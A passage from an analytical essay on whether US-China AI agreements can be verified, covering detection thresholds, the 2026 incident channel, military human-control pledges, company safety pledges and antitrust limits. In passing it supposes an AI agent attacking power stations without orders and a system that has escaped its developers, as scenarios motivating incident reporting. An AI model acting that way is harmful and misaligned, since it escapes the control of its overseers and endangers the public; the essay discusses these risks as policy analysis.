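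A rival needs cooperation to see what the machines are doing. The INF factory sensor suggests how this might work. A device attached to a data centre could report only whether any training run had exceeded the limit, without revealing the model, the data or the customers. Both governments would need to be sure that the device could not give false reports or be used for spying. Commercial chips already have features that protect data from hackers, but an owner with physical control of the machine and the resources of a state is a much stronger opponent. Engineers have proposed several ways to meet this standard, but none has the track record of the seals, cameras and inspectors used in nuclear plants.

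A neutral body could run the checks and tell each government only whether the other was complying. Coe and Vaynman think this would in principle remove the conflict between transparency and security, if both sides trusted the monitor. In Iraq, American intelligence penetrated the United Nations body that did the monitoring, a precedent Chinese officials would remember.

In one respect, AI is better suited to inspection than most subjects of arms control. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be safest where civilian companies run the sites and few other secrets are nearby, and in 2026 companies still train the leading models in both countries, mostly to sell them. If either government moved this work into a secret military project, as some Americans have proposed, accepting inspection would become much more dangerous. Civilian and military uses are already mixing. By November 2024, Anthropic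 had placed a model in a top-secret American government system for tests related to nuclear weapons. Governments that want the option of an agreement therefore have a reason to keep military AI in separate buildings.

### How much certainty different agreements need

A ban that no cheat could evade needs much more verification than other AI agreements, but it is usually what people have in mind when they say that an AI agreement can't be verified. Suppose a government gains g by cheating if nobody notices, and loses l if its rival finds out and ends the agreement. The government should expect to lose by cheating if the chance of detection is more than g/(g + l). The gains in this table are invented, and the loss is 10 in each case.

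| Agreement | Gain from cheating (g) | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | 1 | 9% |
| Shared safety testing | 3 | 23% |
| Cap on training | 15 | 60% |
| Moratorium | 90 | 90% |

A hotline for AI accidents, such as the one Washington announced after the September 2026 summit with China, needs almost no verification. If a government stayed silent about an accident, its rival would be no worse informed than without the hotline. A false report could do more harm, for instance by disguising an attack as a malfunction, so each side would still want to check reports against its own intelligence.

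Shared testing requires a developer to hand over a model or let outsiders query it. A participant could cheat by submitting a less dangerous model than the one it keeps, but it would gain little, because nobody in this kind of agreement gives up the right to build models. The main risk is that the tests reveal how to use the models in attacks or how to copy them. The two governments could start by exchanging testing methods and running the tests themselves.

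A cap on training needs real monitoring, but the monitoring need not be perfect. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter less when the other side already has a hundred. Similarly, a small breach of a generous training cap would bring only a modest lead. Repeated checks also help. If monitors have a 20 per cent chance of noticing a forbidden training run in any month, they have a 74 per cent chance of catching one that lasts six months, but a 36 per cent chance if it lasts two.

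False alarms need as much attention as missed violations. If monitors check 200 data centres a month and wrongly suspect one in a hundred, they will raise two false alarms each time. An agreement that collapsed at the first suspicion would not last long, so the parties would need a way to ask questions and arrange a closer inspection before either resumed racing.

A moratorium on frontier training needs the most certainty, since a successful cheat would be racing alone. It is simpler to check in one respect, because any large training run is a breach, whatever its exact size. But the data centres would still be serving customers with existing models, and their owners could turn them back to training within days. Under the INF Treaty, the two sides destroyed the missiles it banned. A moratorium of comparable strength might have to shut down some of the largest computing sites or put them under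 joint supervision, at great cost to their owners. If the moratorium were valuable enough that its collapse meant a loss of 30 instead of 10, the chance of detection needed in the table would fall from 90 to 75 per cent, still far more than satellites alone are likely to provide.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe set similar conditions for the cartel they propose. It could survive some cheating only if nobody could keep an advantage secret for long and the advantage was limited. They accept that it would fail if the first state to reach AGI could eliminate its rivals. This is awkward for supporters of a moratorium, many of whom believe that superintelligence would bring that kind of power. The more decisive they think it would be, the better the verification they have to demand. Their best reply is that the same belief makes the moratorium more valuable to both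 sides, but this reply works only if governments also believe that whoever built the system would probably lose control of it.

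## What rival governments and companies have agreed so far

The United States and China have so far agreed to hold talks on AI, to set up a channel for reporting incidents and, according to the US government, to keep humans involved in military decisions. These agreements need very little verification because none of them limits what either country may build. Companies have made bolder promises, though Anthropic has already withdrawn one of the most ambitious.

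A promise that requires little sacrifice is a weak signal in Kydd's sense, so how much each step requires a party to give up matters as much as whether the party kept its word.

### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The one-day meeting produced no joint statement or other visible result, and there was no second round before Biden left office.

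At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States gave up nothing, because an American policy review had adopted the same rule in 2022. China may have given up slightly more, since American officials had been urging it to make such a promise. But the Chinese Communist Party guards its control of the army closely, so it is unlikely to want a machine to make that decision.

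Neither government can check whether the other is keeping this promise. The promise is also narrow, because it leaves both free to use AI to analyse the radar and satellite data that would warn a leader of an attack. A president with ten minutes to decide and only an AI system's assessment to go on would still formally be in control. The statement may have some value within each government, since a general who wanted to automate a launch would have to argue for breaking a public promise. But TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* noted in May 2026 that little further cooperation had followed.

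### The Beijing summit

Donald Trump's visit to Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026 revived the subject. A few days later, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, reported that the two presidents had agreed to talks between their governments. It quoted a Foreign Ministry spokesman, who spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance. Bessent had been more specific, describing a "protocol" to keep the most capable models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals.

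The summit as a whole had the same ambiguity. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compared the two governments' accounts and found that Washington advertised deals and Beijing a doctrine. Both claimed to have achieved stability but meant different things by it. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, concluded that strategic competition had not changed and that later meetings would manage tensions without resolving the main conflicts.

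Bessent's protocol could have been a test of Chinese intentions, because China would have had to give up something significant to accept it. Several of China's best models are free for anyone to download, including criminals, and a developer can't take a model back once people have copied it. A serious agreement to keep such models from non-state actors would therefore require Chinese companies to stop releasing them, while American companies that already keep their best models on their own servers would have to change much less. The agreement the two governments announced in September did not include any restriction on these releases.

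### What the September texts commit each side to

The United States and China held talks on AI between 20 and 23 September 2026, during trade negotiations in New York and Washington. Xi arrived for a state visit that week, and both governments then announced a continuing dialogue. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had described the planned talks as the first between the two countries on AI under Trump.

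The American terms are in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The Chinese terms are in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and a Commerce Ministry statement summarised in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

| | American text | Chinese texts |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "Super intelligence", or SI | Artificial intelligence, or AI |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
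| Next session | By November 2026 | In November (Xinhua), or before the end of November (Commerce Ministry) |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |

The two sides' texts agree on almost everything except the name. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel, oppose tolls* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both presidents had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The Chinese announcements kept to "AI". So despite its name, the Super Intelligence Dialogue is not a negotiation about superintelligence.

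Taken literally, the texts commit each government to meet again, exchange views and help set up a channel. They don't oblige either government to report an incident, answer a message or change how it develops AI. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the American text doesn't define "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, thought it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

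In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union made a firmer commitment by specifying which events required them to contact each other. They promised to give immediate notice of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. Without such a duty, a communication channel can easily go unused. In February 2023, for example, Beijing declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

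Even so, the channel could be useful. Suppose an AI agent began to shut down American power stations, though nobody in Beijing had ordered it to attack. Washington might think an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. If China would report 90 per cent of real accidents, and would falsely report 30 per cent of deliberate attacks as accidents, a report should raise Washington's estimate of the chance of an accident from 50 to 75 per cent.

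But once Washington expects reports, silence becomes alarming and, with the same numbers, should lower the estimate to about 13 per cent. A government that didn't yet know one of its systems had escaped would look guilty. Both sides would therefore benefit from a rule that lets either ask about an incident and lets the other reply that it doesn't know and is investigating.

Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* quotes Trump as saying before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. He did not describe the dialogue as a step towards restraint. Xi called for AI development to remain under human control but didn't propose slowing it.

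CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the US and Chinese governments would set up the channel and speed up work on military crisis communications. The summit produced no major breakthrough, but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

The choice of negotiators may affect how long the dialogue lasts. Diplomats and technology officials ran the Geneva talks, while Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade negotiations, are running the new ones. According to an analysis by Fudan University in Shanghai, the trade teams are a relatively frequent and stable channel, but they will probably steer the subject towards trade and export controls. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told AFP in May that discussing chips in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. Because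 the same people handle safety and trade, either side could suspend the safety talks to protest about chips. But each would also have more to lose by walking out, because tariffs and farm exports are part of the same negotiation.

### Shenzhen and after

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech in New York on 10 November, said he expected the dialogue to help the two countries exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings, but warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the countries' differences. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* adds that Bessent thought future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber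 and biological weapons capabilities.

Exchanging test methods would be riskier than talking. A government that shares its method for finding dangerous abilities in a model also reveals which abilities it is looking for and perhaps which ones it can't detect. That information would be useful to a government that planned to cheat on a later agreement. A small exchange, such as a few tests for biological risks, would reveal little and still let each side see whether the other took the work seriously.

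Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of 2026, three days after Washington restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the next day that both presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", and that competition between the two countries would not affect this.

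The Chinese account was vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention an agreement on military decisions. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed that having guardrails was good, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026), which gives no details of what the guardrails would be.

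Bessent's own wording also varied. He once spoke of "any" military decision that AI makes, but at other times only of major operations. The difference matters because automatic weapons already shoot down incoming missiles faster than a person could react, and neither country is likely to give them up. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or approves a plan in the morning that AI systems carry out for the rest of the day.

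On the narrow reading, the United States has to change almost nothing now to keep the promise, since a Pentagon directive first issued in 2012 already requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Keeping it could become a disadvantage if AI systems learned to plan whole campaigns much faster than human staffs, because a country that broke the promise would then fight faster than one that kept it. An outsider would struggle to tell whether anyone had broken it, because a rival can see a missile arrive but not who or what ordered the launch.

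Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it.

### Why Washington and Beijing prefer different forums

Washington wants the dialogue to stay between the two governments. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States has also asked the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, not to govern AI. China also supports talks with Washington but wants the United Nations to be the main channel for global rules, its Foreign Ministry said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with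 U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

A follower of Carr would notice that China and the United States each favour the forum where they are stronger. Developing countries that want access to AI have most of the votes at the United Nations, and Beijing has courted them. American companies lead in the technology, so Washington would have more to lose from rules that others wrote. These preferences show little about whether either government would accept limits on itself.

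The G20 summit near Miami, due on 14 and 15 December, offered another chance. Patrick (2026) reported in July, in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, that American officials were cutting back the group's agenda and saw the event as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet. Trump told Fox News that Xi planned to come, according to *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) in the Russian newspaper AiF. On 4 December he was less definite, telling reporters that China would be represented but not by whom, according to *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026) on the Romanian news site Realitatea.

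Tariffs were likely to take up much of any meeting between Trump and Xi. The existing trade truce was due to end on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The United States didn't want the G20 to govern AI, so anything new on the subject was more likely to come from the two presidents than from the group.

### Would a realist have predicted this?

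Realists would have expected most of these steps. An agreement to exchange views avoids both of Mearsheimer's obstacles, cheating and relative gains, because neither side can gain much from it, even by cheating. Governments have also agreed to things they already wanted to do, such as keeping control of their own nuclear weapons.

But optimists about cooperation would have expected the same steps. Osgood's plan began with small steps, and the Cold War hotline came before the treaties that limited missiles. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Beijing would accept burdensome limits on AI. If Beijing were 90 per cent likely to set up an incident channel whether or not it would accept such limits, the channel's creation should leave that person's estimate unchanged.

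The timing is slightly more informative, because the presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen only days after the new chip rule. This counts against the cruder claim that the rivalry makes any cooperation impossible, but it doesn't show that either side would accept a limit that hurt its own interests. Better evidence would be a duty to report incidents, or an embarrassing test result that one side shared with the other.

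### What makes companies more likely to cooperate

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who were all working with OpenAI, argued that market pressure could lead each AI company to spend less on safety than all of them would prefer. They identified five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is a company's trust that the others will cooperate, and each of the other four changes one of the payoffs labelled earlier.

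The table uses the earlier stag hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, where a company needs to be at least 67 per cent sure that its rival will cooperate. The last column shows how far changing a payoff by one point lowers that threshold.

| Factor | Example | Change | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Companies that hold back also pool their safety research | R rises to 5 | 50% |
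| Low exposure | A company that waits alone loses few customers | S rises to 1 | 50% |
| Low advantage | A company that races alone gains little from it | T falls to 2 | 50% |
| Shared downside | An accident in a joint race would damage the whole industry | P falls to 1 | 50% |

All four changes together would make holding back at least as good as racing, whatever the rival did. But in a prisoner's dilemma, a larger shared downside may not be enough by itself to do this, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's first change showed.

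Askell, Brundage and Hadfield recommended correcting the mistaken belief that there is little room to cooperate, working together on shared research problems, opening development to outside scrutiny, and rewarding companies that meet high standards. Several of the promises companies have made since then follow this advice, particularly on scrutiny, but none has removed the pressure to keep up with rivals.

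### A promise to pause, withdrawn

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing the risks of its models. Under it, the company would pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below set thresholds. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made their own safety commitments through a Chinese industry body.

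These promises show that companies on both sides will publicly accept similar principles. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it has to do little to keep its promise until one of its models comes close to them. It can then tighten its safeguards, stop, or change the rules.

Anthropic changed its safety rules in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its unilateral pledge and would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new rules instead rely on published plans for improving safety and regular reports on risk.

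A realist would have predicted this, because the old pledge exposed Anthropic to S, the payoff from holding back alone, when its rivals had made no equally firm promise. Anthropic could reasonably argue that stopping while less careful companies took the lead might make the world more dangerous.

But the new condition has a serious weakness, because Anthropic will consider a pause when it is far ahead and therefore under the least pressure. Armstrong and colleagues found that companies cut safety the most in a close race, and two companies with this policy would both keep going if they were level. A promise to pause if named rivals also pause, with outside checks, would suit a close race better. It would leave Anthropic less exposed than the original pledge did and give its rivals a reason to respond.

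The episode is good evidence that one company's promise is fragile when holding back alone puts it at a disadvantage. It is weaker evidence about joint agreements, since Anthropic's rivals had not promised it anything in return.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The idea of slowing down together received more attention later in the year. An open letter such as "Pacing the Frontier" can show support for it, but a signature doesn't oblige a company to slow down.

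Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further by committing Anthropic to the first of its three proposed steps, whether or not other companies did the same. The steps were: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk posted that Amodei was right but did not open his own company, xAI, to outsiders.

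This exchange resembles Osgood's plan, since one rival took a limited step and another matched it. Fudenberg and Koh suggested this same step as a way to make restraint easier.

Admitting evaluators is a risk for a company, because they may see trade secrets and their findings could embarrass it or delay a release. But neither company promised to slow down, and both could expect to gain public trust. A company that planned to race might still accept evaluators if it controlled what they could see. The commitment would be a stronger signal if evaluators could watch training as it happened, publish their findings without the company's permission, and tell other companies if it broke an agreed limit.

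By early December the pledges were less than three months old, too recent to show whether the companies would keep them when evaluators found a problem that was expensive to fix. A realist would expect companies to have difficulty with the second step, when they have to slow down. Two companies that kept their word to each other might also lose ground to a third.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

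Large companies already have auditors and board committees, so the accord is easy to sign. They might have had selfish reasons to sign, since a voluntary arrangement can weaken the case for a law. The accord also leaves them free to develop AI as fast as they like, which suited a president who had said he would never "stifle" it. Both a realist and an optimist could have predicted the accord, just as they could have predicted the incident channel.

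The accord has one advantage over Anthropic's old pledge, which is that no company had to take the risk of going first. Six companies, several of them direct competitors, accepted the same terms on the same day. If auditors used a common standard, the companies could compare each other's controls. That would be a useful basis for a later limit on pace, but the signatories have not agreed to such a limit.

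### How a government can bind them all

American AI companies, unlike the two governments, are subject to an authority that can make law for all of them. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a legal penalty worth more than 2 on any company that races would make holding back the better choice whatever the others do, so the companies wouldn't have to trust each other. If regulators catch only half of the offenders, the penalty has to be worth more than 4 to have the same effect.

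Without such a law, a private agreement to slow down could be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by two AI companies to delay their next models would limit what customers could buy. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, and they settled the case. An AI pause would have a different purpose, because it would be meant to delay a dangerous technology rather than one that protected the public.

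Good intentions are not a reliable defence, however. A society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 and held that arguments against competition itself should be made to Congress. An AI company that said competition made its products dangerous would be making much the same argument.

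Competition law allows less ambitious forms of cooperation. Companies can usually share safety research or hire the same evaluators, as long as they don't use this to fix prices or agree on release dates. They can also lobby together for rules that would slow them all, because the Supreme Court held in 1961 that competition law generally does not apply to joint lobbying. Congress could exempt a safety agreement from competition law or make its terms compulsory.

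This limits what the companies' record can show about states. If American companies fail to slow down together, that is partly because their government has chosen not to make them. An American law would not apply to DeepSeek or Alibaba, but Beijing could impose similar limits on its own developers. An agreement between the two countries would rely on each government to police its own companies, and Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat on this.
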